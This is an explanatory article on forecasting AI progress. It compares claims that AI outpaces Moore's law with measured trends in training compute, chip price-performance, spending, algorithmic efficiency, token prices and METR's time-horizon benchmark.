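# Can AI progress be forecast? Growth faster than Moore's law and the problem of testing predictions

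## Moore's law and the claim that AI will outpace it

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. It began in 1965 as one engineer's forecast, and for half a century it was the standard example of fast, steady technical progress. People who build artificial intelligence (AI), computer systems that write, reason, program and do other work that used to need a human mind, now often say that their field moves faster than that. Whether they are right is largely a matter of measurement. Whether anyone can forecast the growth is a separate question, because the speed of growth does not determine how predictable it is.

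### Moore's two predictions

In April 1965 Gordon Moore, research director of the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, published *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* in a trade magazine. An integrated circuit is a single piece of silicon that carries many electronic components, such as transistors. Moore argued that putting more components on a chip lowered the cost of each, but only up to a point, beyond which so many chips came out defective that the cost per component rose again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had been roughly doubling every year, and Moore saw no reason why it should not continue to do so for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975.

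Moore made his forecast by extrapolation, continuing a past trend forward, from very little data. The management scholar Ethan Mollick counts five data points on Moore's graph in *Establishing Moore's Law* (2006). In *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 interview with Scientific American, Moore recalled that he had no real feeling for how precise the forecast was. He wanted to persuade readers that integrated circuits would make electronics cheap.

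The forecast still came true. Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, analyzed the causes of the growth. Yearly doubling since 1959 had produced growth by a factor of about 65,000. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to clever design, which left less of the chip's surface unused. He expected chips to keep growing and lines to keep shrinking at the same pace. But he expected at most another factor of four from design, because the newest type of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, was already close to the greatest possible density. He therefore lowered the forecast to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

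Moore's second prediction was better reasoned than his first but less accurate. Charge-coupled memories failed because natural background radiation disturbed them, so the slowdown he expected within five years came almost at once. Mollick shows that Moore predicted the new rate of growth correctly but overestimated how many components the chips of the late 1970s would hold.

### From a forecast to a plan

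The meaning of Moore's law changed as the industry changed. By the early 1980s people applied it mainly to memory chips, and later also to processor speed. In a popular version, computer performance doubles every 18 months. "I never said 18 months," Moore told Scientific American, and none of the writers Mollick asked could trace the number's source. Mollick's fit to memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s gives a doubling every 26 months. He concludes that "Moore's law" is a series of different laws that replaced one another, and that the revisions made it look like one accurate statement. Charts added to this impression. Moore's 1975 graph has no chips from 1965 to 1968, because he plotted only products near the limit of what manufacturers could make and found none in those years. Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the graph in two widely read articles in 1977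 without that qualification.

The industry also worked to keep the law true. Moore called it a self-fulfilling prophecy in the 1997 interview because companies knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive, and the industry association drew up road maps for doing so. Mollick describes how competition enforced the pace for 64K memory chips, which followed the 16K generation of the late 1970s. Japanese firms improved their existing designs and reached the market almost two years before most American firms, which had tried to build in techniques meant for the generation after 64K. The latecomers had to match falling prices while their costs were still high, so trying to jump ahead of the curve could also lose a firm money.

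This makes Moore's law a less straightforward success for forecasting than its reputation suggests. The industry planned its spending around the curve, so its results were not an independent test of it. Planning alone cannot explain the record either, since no plan can produce a physically impossible chip. The engineers also had a great deal of money and, for decades, had not yet reached the physical limits.

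### The arithmetic of doubling

Growth is exponential when a quantity multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. If its doubling time is T months, it doubles 12/T times a year, so it grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) a year. Conversely, a quantity that grows by a factor of g a year has a doubling time of T = 12/log₂(g) months.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in ten years |
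|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.41 times | 32 times |
| 18 months | 1.59 times | about 100 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | about 1,000 times |
| 5.2 months | about 5 times | about 9 million times |
| 3.6 months | about 10 times | about 10 billion times |

Doubling every 18 months rather than every 24 makes a quantity about three times as large after a decade. Popular accounts of Moore's law tend to ignore this difference.

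On an ordinary chart, exponential growth looks flat for a long time and then seems to rise suddenly. Forecasters therefore prefer a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Steady exponential growth then forms a straight line, which can be extended with a ruler to make a forecast. Moore plotted his points this way in 1965. However, large errors look small on such a chart. If the scale runs from 60 components to 60,000, a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two misses by only a tenth of the chart's height.

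### The claim about AI

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, compared AI with Moore's law in *Three Observations*, an essay of February 2025. He wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that "Moore's law changed the world at 2x every 18 months; this is unbelievably stronger." His example was the price per token, the fragment of a word by which companies charge for AI text, which he said fell about 150-fold between OpenAI's model GPT-4 in early 2023 and its successor GPT-4o in mid-2024. A tenfold fall each year means that the cost halves every 3.6 months. Moore disowned the 18-month figure, but the correct, longer one would have widened the gap. Nine months later, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) put the fall at 40-fold a year. The research group Epoch AI also found that prices fell rapidly, but at very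 different rates for different tasks.

In his two other observations, Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the economic and social value of intelligence grows faster than exponentially as intelligence increases linearly.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, told the news site TechCrunch in January 2025 that his company's systems are "progressing way faster than Moore's Law". His evidence, as given in Slashdot's *Nvidia's Huang Says His AI Chips Are Improving Faster Than Moore's Law*, was a thousandfold improvement in ten years. That is far more than the factor of 32 that comes from doubling every two years, but about the same as the 1,024 that comes from doubling every year. The 1965 version of Moore's law and Slashdot's report both use yearly doubling.

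The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the strongest claim. They argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that the work AI systems could do grows about 25-fold, because each year a unit of computing does about ten times as much AI work and companies install about 2.5 times as much computing. AI's contribution to research is small at first, so its growth barely affects the total. Once it rivals the human contribution, the total starts to grow at roughly AI's rate. To illustrate that pace, they imagine the last hundred years compressed into ten, with about 200 days between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb.

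### Four things that "outpacing" can mean

Altman was writing about prices, Huang about machines, and MacAskill and Moorhouse about technology as a whole. "Outpacing Moore's law" can mean that developers use more computing power, that the same ability gets cheaper, that the best systems become more capable, or that the world changes faster. Readers easily confuse these meanings. TechRadar, for example, reported Altman's remark about prices under a headline about AI itself progressing faster than Moore's law.

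Computing power can grow without getting cheaper. A company that builds ten data centres where it had one has ten times the computing power but may have made no technical advance. In a speech published in NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026), Huang claims that computing power increased by a factor of 40 million in ten years. The comparison starts with a 2016 computer that had eight chips and performed 170 trillion operations a second. One rack of the new system has 72 chips and performs 3.6 million trillion. That is about 21,000 times as much per machine but only about 2,400 times as much per chip, which is a doubling roughly every 11 months. The remaining factor of about 17,000 must come from something other than faster chips, such as joining more of them together. Moore's law was about cost from the start, so its nearest counterpart in AI is the price of computation or of a fixed level of ability,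 not the total computing power that companies buy.

A falling price also doesn't show that the best systems are improving. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and that by early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04. That roughly 500-fold drop applies to work that a 2022 model could already do, and it helps much less with problems that no model can solve. Cheaper computation does let a model spend longer on a hard question, but researchers have to measure how much that improves its ability.

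Ability has no obvious unit, so its growth is hard to compare with a doubling law. In Altman's formula, ability A equals k·log(R), where R is resources and k is a constant. If R multiplies by g every year, A rises by k·log(g) every year, so exponential growth in resources produces only linear growth in ability. Another researcher could score the same models by 2^A and report exponential progress. Neither would be wrong, because a raw test score does not define "twice as able". Researchers have looked for scales with a natural unit, notably the length of the tasks that a model can complete.

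The largest leap in the argument is from what AI can do to how much it changes the world. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the number of transistors per chip grew a millionfold over about forty years, but the economy and daily life changed far less. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in stressing the effects of its products, conceded in November 2025 that computers had learned to converse while "not much about the world changed". It expected day-to-day life to keep feeling surprisingly constant. Altman had written in *Three Observations* that people would mostly spend 2025 as they had spent 2024. He argues from ability to large effects by observing that value grows faster than exponentially, but the essay offers no measurement of this. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect uneven change, with quick progress in mathematics and computer science, slower progress where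 researchers must wait for experiments, as in drug development, and still slower change in institutions that run on human schedules.

### Three answers to the question

Some people hold that progress can be forecast by extending past trends. Altman's remark that the laws relating resources to performance are accurate "over many orders of magnitude" is an example. This view is attractive because the forecaster need not know the causes. In 1965 Moore could not have listed all the inventions that later chips would depend on, but his forecast of the number of components was still right. The weakness of this view is that the rate of growth can change, as Moore had to announce in 1975.

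Others expect the trends to accelerate because AI will help to improve AI. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) called the use of present tools to build better ones "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and added that if a decade's research could be done in a year, the rate of progress would be quite different. Such feedback would make each doubling take less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the times add up to 12/(1 − 0.9) = 120 months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into ten years. Some physical limit would intervene long before that. The early part of such a curve is hard to distinguish from growth with a constant doubling time. The first three doublings take 32.5 months instead of 36, a difference that uncertain data could easily hide, although the two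 forecasts for the tenth year differ enormously.

A third group doubts that anyone can usefully forecast change over long periods. A trend in chips or prices may hold for decades and still leave open what people will do with the result. OpenAI expressed some of this doubt in its 2025 statement, which gives confident dates but also includes the remark "Prediction is hard", with AI's effect on jobs as the example. Moore joked in 2015 that after one successful prediction a person should avoid making another (Fortune, 2015). But his own article is hard to reconcile with this doubt. Besides the 65,000 components, he foresaw home computers, automatic controls for cars and personal portable communications equipment when computers were large and expensive. He gave a date for the component count but not for the inventions.

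## Measured growth in computing power and falling costs

Researchers can measure computing power and prices more directly than the other parts of the claim about AI, because both have natural units. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on November 5, 2026, contains the main public data series.

| Quantity | Growth in one year | Doubling time | Start of series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5 times | 5.2 months | 2020 |
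| Cost of training | 3.5 times | 6.6 months | none stated |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | 9 months | 2024 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | 21 months | 2023 |

Training compute doubles about four times as fast as the performance that a dollar buys. Most of the difference is money.

### Computation used in training

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Frontier models are the most capable of their time, though Epoch AI selects them for its data series by training compute alone. When developers don't publish the number, analysts estimate it from the sizes of the model and its training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. For a standard language model, the usual approximation is 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training) and D is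 the number of tokens in the training text. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²³ operations.

These estimates are rough. In Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the database behind the series, a "confident" estimate should be right within a factor of 3 in either direction, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of 30. Such errors matter less over a long trend. If all the newest estimates were three times too high and the oldest were right, true growth since 2020 would be about 4.2 times a year instead of 5. But according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025, so the newest part of the series is the least reliable.

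In 2024 Epoch AI checked the trend by projecting forward from GPT-3. If computing power had grown 4 times a year, the largest model of March 2023 would have used 1 × 10²⁵ operations, and at 5 times a year it would have used 3 × 10²⁵. OpenAI released GPT-4 that month, and Epoch estimates that it used 2 × 10²⁵. The growth rates came from data that included GPT-4, however, so this was not an independent test. A fairer test is a hindcast, in which the forecasting method uses only data up to a past date. In data up to June 2020, growth was 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times for those at the frontier. Those rates would have put GPT-4 between about 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch's estimate falls inside that range, but the top is almost nine times the bottom.

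*AI and Compute*, an earlier and more famous extrapolation, did worse. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, published it in May 2018. They found that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012. OpenAI later corrected the figure to 3.4 months, which is about 11.5-fold growth a year. The total increase was more than 300,000-fold, from the image classifier AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a system that taught itself the board game Go. Amodei and Hernandez cautioned that the past trend could not show how long the growth would last.

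Growth in training compute slowed at about the time OpenAI published "AI and Compute". Epoch AI dates the slowdown to around 2018, with an 80% interval from October 2016 to August 2019, and finds growth of about 4.2 times a year afterwards. If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months from GPT-3 onwards, the largest model of March 2023 would have used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, fifteen times the estimate for GPT-4.

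Part of the slowdown comes from the choice of models. Epoch AI's preferred fit leaves out AlphaGo Zero, which is a poor guide to other systems because it used most of its computation to simulate games. The slowdown remains without it. One possible cause, though Epoch AI is not confident in it, is that experiments before 2018 were small compared with the computing power already available, so researchers could scale them up quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 10²² operations, they needed large dedicated clusters. If this explanation is right, the 2018 trend reflected a one-time use of spare computing capacity.

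### What a dollar of chips buys

Epoch AI measures price-performance, the amount of computation that a fixed sum buys, by dividing the total peak computing power of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars. The series covers 24 kinds of chip from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. Because a chip can perform more operations a second on shorter, less precise numbers, the measure multiplies speed by the number of bits in each number. This keeps a switch to shorter numbers from counting as progress. An exponential curve fitted to the 12 quarters gives growth of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Calculating growth from only the first and last quarters would give about 40% a year.

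Growth was very uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A forecaster who extended the trend in mid-2024 would have expected little progress just before the fastest growth in the series. A comparison over nine years gives more reason to trust the trend. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what its P100 cost in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. That also comes to about 49% a year.

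Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year for growth in computing power per dollar lies between the two common versions of Moore's law, which give 41% and 59%. Huang's much higher figure for Nvidia's systems compared speed without adjusting for price, and the faster machines cost more. The 49% figure uses peak speeds from specification sheets, which real programs seldom reach. It also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, which makes the chips look cheap. Elsewhere, Epoch AI puts the historical improvement at only about 30% a year, slower than either version of Moore's law.

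### Dividing the growth between money and chips

If a developer spends 3.5 times as much each year, and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computation, its training compute grows 3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2-fold a year, almost exactly the measured rate. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add, increased spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth. With constant spending, training compute would grow about 54-fold in a decade instead of about nine million-fold.

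The match is closer than the data justify. The compute series starts in 2020 and the chip series in 2023, and chips bought in one quarter may train models for years afterwards. The cost figure is also in doubt. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Multiplying 2.4 by 1.49 gives about 3.6, well short of 5. Their cost series includes energy and the share of the hardware's value used up in training each model. For a few key models, such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, they also estimated the cost of staff. Chips and staff were the largest expenses for these models, while energy made up just 2% to 6% of the total.

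Another omission has the opposite effect. The chip series excludes, by design, the gain from shorter numbers, which let a developer perform more operations for the same money. Epoch AI credits shorter numbers with an eightfold improvement in energy efficiency over ten years, or about 23% a year. If the saving in money was similar, the product rises to 6.4 with the higher cost figure and 4.4 with the lower one, on either side of the measured rate of 5. With either figure, higher spending accounts for roughly three fifths to two thirds of the growth, so the conclusion still holds, although the close match between 5.2 and the measured rate is partly luck.

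### How long spending can keep growing

Growth in AI computing power depends on spending, so it can last only as long as someone can pay for it. According to Epoch AI, total capital spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. So far the leading developers have increased their computing power faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, together used about 15% to 20% of working capacity at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their computing power each year while the world total triples, a 20% share would grow to about 80% within five years. After that, their computing power could grow no faster than chip production.

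Growth in chip production has slowed. The computing power of chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

If the whole industry tried to quadruple its computing power every year while chips improved by 49% a year, annual spending would have to grow by a factor of 4/1.49, or about 2.7. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of the world's present output. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth, and it calls the present growth in computing "not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon". On its dashboard, however, it expects the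 trends to continue through 2030. The two views are compatible for a while, because the largest developers can still take capacity from other users. Even if spending stayed constant, total computing power would keep growing for years as new and better chips were added to the stock.

Whether investors will supply the money is harder to judge. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic's building plans as a case study and concludes that finance is unlikely to be the first limit. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The companies that build most of the data centres have less room to increase spending. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on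 course, as of June 2026, to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Beyond that point they have to draw down savings, borrow or find outside investors.

Electricity use grows with the number of chips. The power needed to train a frontier model doubles each year, more slowly than training compute grows, because chips have become more efficient and training runs longer. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. A gigawatt is roughly enough for a million American homes. The company expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its capacity will grow about 2.5 times a year, after tripling in each of the previous two years.

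In the short run, construction time limits how fast computing power can grow. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so analysts can already see much of what will be running in 2028. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest now, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip in 2023. Meta's Hyperion site should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, but the trend would require about 6 million by then. To stay on the trend, companies would have to expand other sites a great deal or already be building larger ones.

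### Doing the same with less computation

Developers also learn to reach a given level of performance with fewer operations. Researchers call this a gain in algorithmic efficiency, although better training data also contribute to it. If a 2025 method needs a tenth of the computation that a 2024 method needed for the same result, efficiency has grown tenfold. Multiplying actual computation by this gain gives "effective compute", the amount the older method would have needed.

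In an early estimate from 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI rebuilt 15 published image classifiers and found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, had fallen 44-fold. According to Epoch AI, that is a doubling of efficiency every 16 months, only a little faster than the popular version of Moore's law. The measured gain depends on the level of performance chosen as the target. Better methods look unimportant if the target is easy, because early models could reach it with somewhat more computation. Early models might have needed an astronomical amount to reach a hard target, which makes the measured gain enormous.

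For language models the standard estimate comes from Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a formula for a model's prediction error L:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D the amount of training data, E the error that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants. They then assumed that each parameter and each token becomes more effective by a constant percentage every year, and fitted the percentages to models from 2012 to 2023. The computation needed to reach a given error fell about threefold a year, halving roughly every eight months. This estimate is very uncertain, and on updated data Epoch AI gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year.

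Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how large a model needs to be to reach a given test score. They trained a series of small reference models and fitted a curve that predicts test scores from the number of parameters. They then used the curve to estimate how many parameters a reference model would need to match another model's score. Dividing that number by the other model's actual parameter count gives that model's "capability density". Among 29 open models scored on five benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), the highest density doubled every 3.3 months, which means it grew about 12-fold a year. Nature Machine Intelligence published the study as a cover article in November 2025, according to Tsinghua University.

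High density makes a model cheap to run but does not show that it was cheap to train, because a developer can raise a small model's density by training it on far more text, which takes more computation. Measured growth in density also depends on the choice of tests. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) applied the same idea to factual knowledge in 100 open models. If density had doubled every 3.5 months, models of a fixed size would have gained about 15 percentage points of accuracy a year. The actual gain was about a tenth of that and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Small models have become much better at reasoning problems, but they store about as many facts per parameter as before.

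The highest of these estimates appears in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. For each level of ability, the analysis selects the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line to their compute over time. In data from 2023 to 2025, a weighted average of the slopes implies that the compute needed to reach a given level falls about 60-fold a year, but the weights are subjective. The median slope gives 16-fold. The author expected a 20-fold fall the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

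| Estimate | What falls, for a fixed level of performance | Fall in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Computation to train an image classifier | 1.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Computation for the main training phase of a language model | 3-fold |
| Xiao and colleagues | Number of parameters | 12-fold |
| MIRI | Computation to match an existing model | 16-fold to 60-fold |

Much of the disagreement comes from these different targets. Matching an existing model is easier than building the first of its kind, because the new model can be trained on the existing one's output. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of its larger teacher's ability with 3% of the computation. The usual accounting leaves out the teacher's computation, so the whole saving looks like progress. Ho and colleagues also left out the later phases of training, which became far more important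 after the period their data covers.

The estimates are also statistically fragile. When only a few models define a trend line, one unusual pair can dominate it. OpenAI's GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the computation. A line through those two points implies an improvement of 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, a year, but the difference reflects the two companies' choices rather than a month of discoveries. More elaborate statistical models avoid such results by making assumptions that may be wrong, such as that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. One critic calculates that dropping this assumption could make the estimated growth up to nine times slower. The Epoch AI review gives its author's guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, though the author's own estimates are among those in dispute.

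Efficiency may also depend on scale. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating the trend to 10²³ operations implies a gain of more than 20,000-fold, but that is at least five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. If large gains appear only in large models, part of the measured progress in methods comes from spending and would slow when spending slows. Forecasters who multiply a 5-fold growth in computation by a 3-fold growth in efficiency treat the two trends as independent, although they may have the same cause. Better data are another possible explanation for the efficiency gains, supported by the fact that models improved in the year before the early 2026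 review without much growth in training compute.

### Testing the price claim

Altman cited a 150-fold drop in price from GPT-4 to GPT-4o as an example of his tenfold yearly fall. Customers pay separately for the text they send (input) and the text the model writes (output). OpenAI's published prices, in dollars per million tokens, were as follows:

| Model | Date of price | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
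| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 30.00 | 60.00 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5.00 | 15.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, updated version | August 2024 | 2.50 | 10.00 |

From GPT-4 to GPT-4o, the price fell 6-fold for input and 4-fold for output. Even the August version of GPT-4o was only 12 times cheaper than GPT-4 for input and 6 times cheaper for output. The figure of 150 fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that was 200 times cheaper than GPT-4 for input and 100 times cheaper for output. A customer who sent four tokens for every one received would have paid exactly 150 times less with GPT-4o mini than with GPT-4.

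Neither pair shows a tenfold yearly fall in price. From GPT-4 to GPT-4o, the price fell between 3-fold and 6-fold a year, but GPT-4o was also the better model, so the price of GPT-4's level of performance fell further. Over the 16 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o mini, the price fell about 43-fold a year, but whether GPT-4o mini matched GPT-4's performance depends on the test. By OpenAI's own figures, it did better than GPT-4 at writing short programs but worse on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 82% against 86%. Epoch AI found that the price of achieving a fixed score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. Altman's general rule is therefore at the cautious end of the evidence, but his example names the wrong model.

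The cost of completing a task depends on the price per token, the number of tokens used and how often the model succeeds. If p is the price per token, n the number of tokens a model uses per attempt, and s the share of attempts that succeed, a finished task costs p × n/s on average, leaving aside the cost of checking the results. If the price falls tenfold but a newer model writes five times as many tokens because it reasons at length before answering, the cost only halves. If the newer model also succeeds twice as often, the cost falls to a quarter of the original.

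Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, allowed for this by collecting the prices of running whole benchmarks. For a fixed score, the price fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. This is the best available check on Altman's rule, which sits at the top of the range. The fall is far faster than Moore's law, but part of it comes from cheaper hardware and from competition, which reduces profit margins. In a passage quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, they remove both influences and estimate that efficiency alone lowers the price about 3-fold a year. Ho and colleagues reached the same figure, but for the cost of training models rather than running them, so the agreement proves little.

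Hardware's ability to run AI models can also improve faster than its peak speed, because memory and the links between chips often matter more than arithmetic speed. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that total spending on AI kept rising because usage was growing faster than costs were falling. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after the economist who observed in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines increased coal consumption. Demand can also temporarily reverse a fall in prices. Epoch AI found that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026 because developers wanted more computing power than the industry could supply.

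## Measured growth in what AI systems can do

Ability has no natural unit, and test scores don't provide one, so the same scores can suggest slowing, steady or accelerating progress depending on how they are expressed. Suppose that a model answers 50% of a test's questions correctly, its successor a year later answers 90%, and the next one answers 99%. The gains are 40 and then 9 percentage points, so progress seems to have slowed sharply. The odds, meaning the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, went from 1 to 9 to 99, rising 9-fold and then 11-fold, which is nearly steady growth. The share of wrong answers fell 5-fold and then 10-fold, which looks like acceleration.

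A benchmark also separates models only for a short time. On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of hard multiple-choice science questions, Epoch AI lists a score of 35% for Anthropic's Claude 2 in July 2023 and 87% for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025. Guessing among four answers gives 25%, so models went from near the bottom of the usable range to near the top in two years. A benchmark is saturated when models score so near the top that it no longer separates them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that a good model and an extremely good one both score 100%, and that a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%.

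Combining results from successive tests doesn't produce a long trend, because the tests measure different things. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives an example. In 2013 a forecaster might have projected speech recognition scores to 2015, but could not have predicted from them that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. By 2018 language models beat people on one reading test but were still useless for most tasks.

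Researchers have tried two ways around the problem. The first measures AI ability in an outside unit, human working time. The second puts many tests on one statistical scale.

### The time horizon, step by step

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe the procedure in detail in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

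METR starts with 228 tasks related to software engineering, which range from looking up a fact to programming jobs of up to 30 hours. Each task has written instructions and an automatic check of the solution. Software engineers make timed attempts at the tasks, typically about four per task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a mean of two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR could not get valid times and used an expert's estimate.

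Each model then attempts the tasks several times without help. How long the model itself takes doesn't matter. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time. The constant α is higher for more capable models, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which is zero when p is 50%, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). For example, if a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and a β of 0.7, the curve gives it an 80% chance on 15-minute tasks and a 20% chance on four-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. METR then plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date. The slope of a straight line through the points gives the doubling time.

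A model tends to solve some tasks of a given length nearly every time and fail others nearly every time, so a horizon of one hour doesn't mean that it has an even chance on every one-hour task. Nguyen and Fithian checked how often a model's repeated attempts at the same task all succeeded or all failed. If the attempts were independent, this would have happened in about 60% of cases, but it happened in 83%.

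The logistic curve is also only a convenient choice. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fits logistic curves to a collection of mathematical programming problems, and also tries a formula in which success decays exponentially with human time. Both give similar rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper treats the horizons as summaries of one benchmark that depend on the people and problems chosen, not as fixed properties of the model.

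### From seven months to less than four

METR's original data, released in March 2025, showed horizons doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised the measure with more long tasks and re-estimated 14 models. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that the line through the revised data has a doubling time of about four months, and that four different growth curves fit the data equally well. The two rates are not directly comparable because METR re-estimated no models from before 2023 and found that the trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks.

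Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these 50% horizons, most of them for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

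From GPT-4 to o1, the horizon grew tenfold in 21 months, a doubling every 6.3 months. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, it grew 18-fold in 14 months, a doubling every 3.4 months. These rates use only the end points, and the last end point is especially uncertain because METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

The interval is so wide because METR had too few tasks that were hard enough. To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. Once a model solves some of the hardest tasks, few remain to show where its success rate drops, so the estimate depends more on the assumed shape of the success-rate curve. In its February 2026 progress report, METR described even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated. The next month, it reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to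 20%, with a smaller effect on older models. METR stopped adding models to the chart after Anthropic's Claude Mythos in May.

On November 20, 2026, METR published a new version, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Across the old and new task sets, the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

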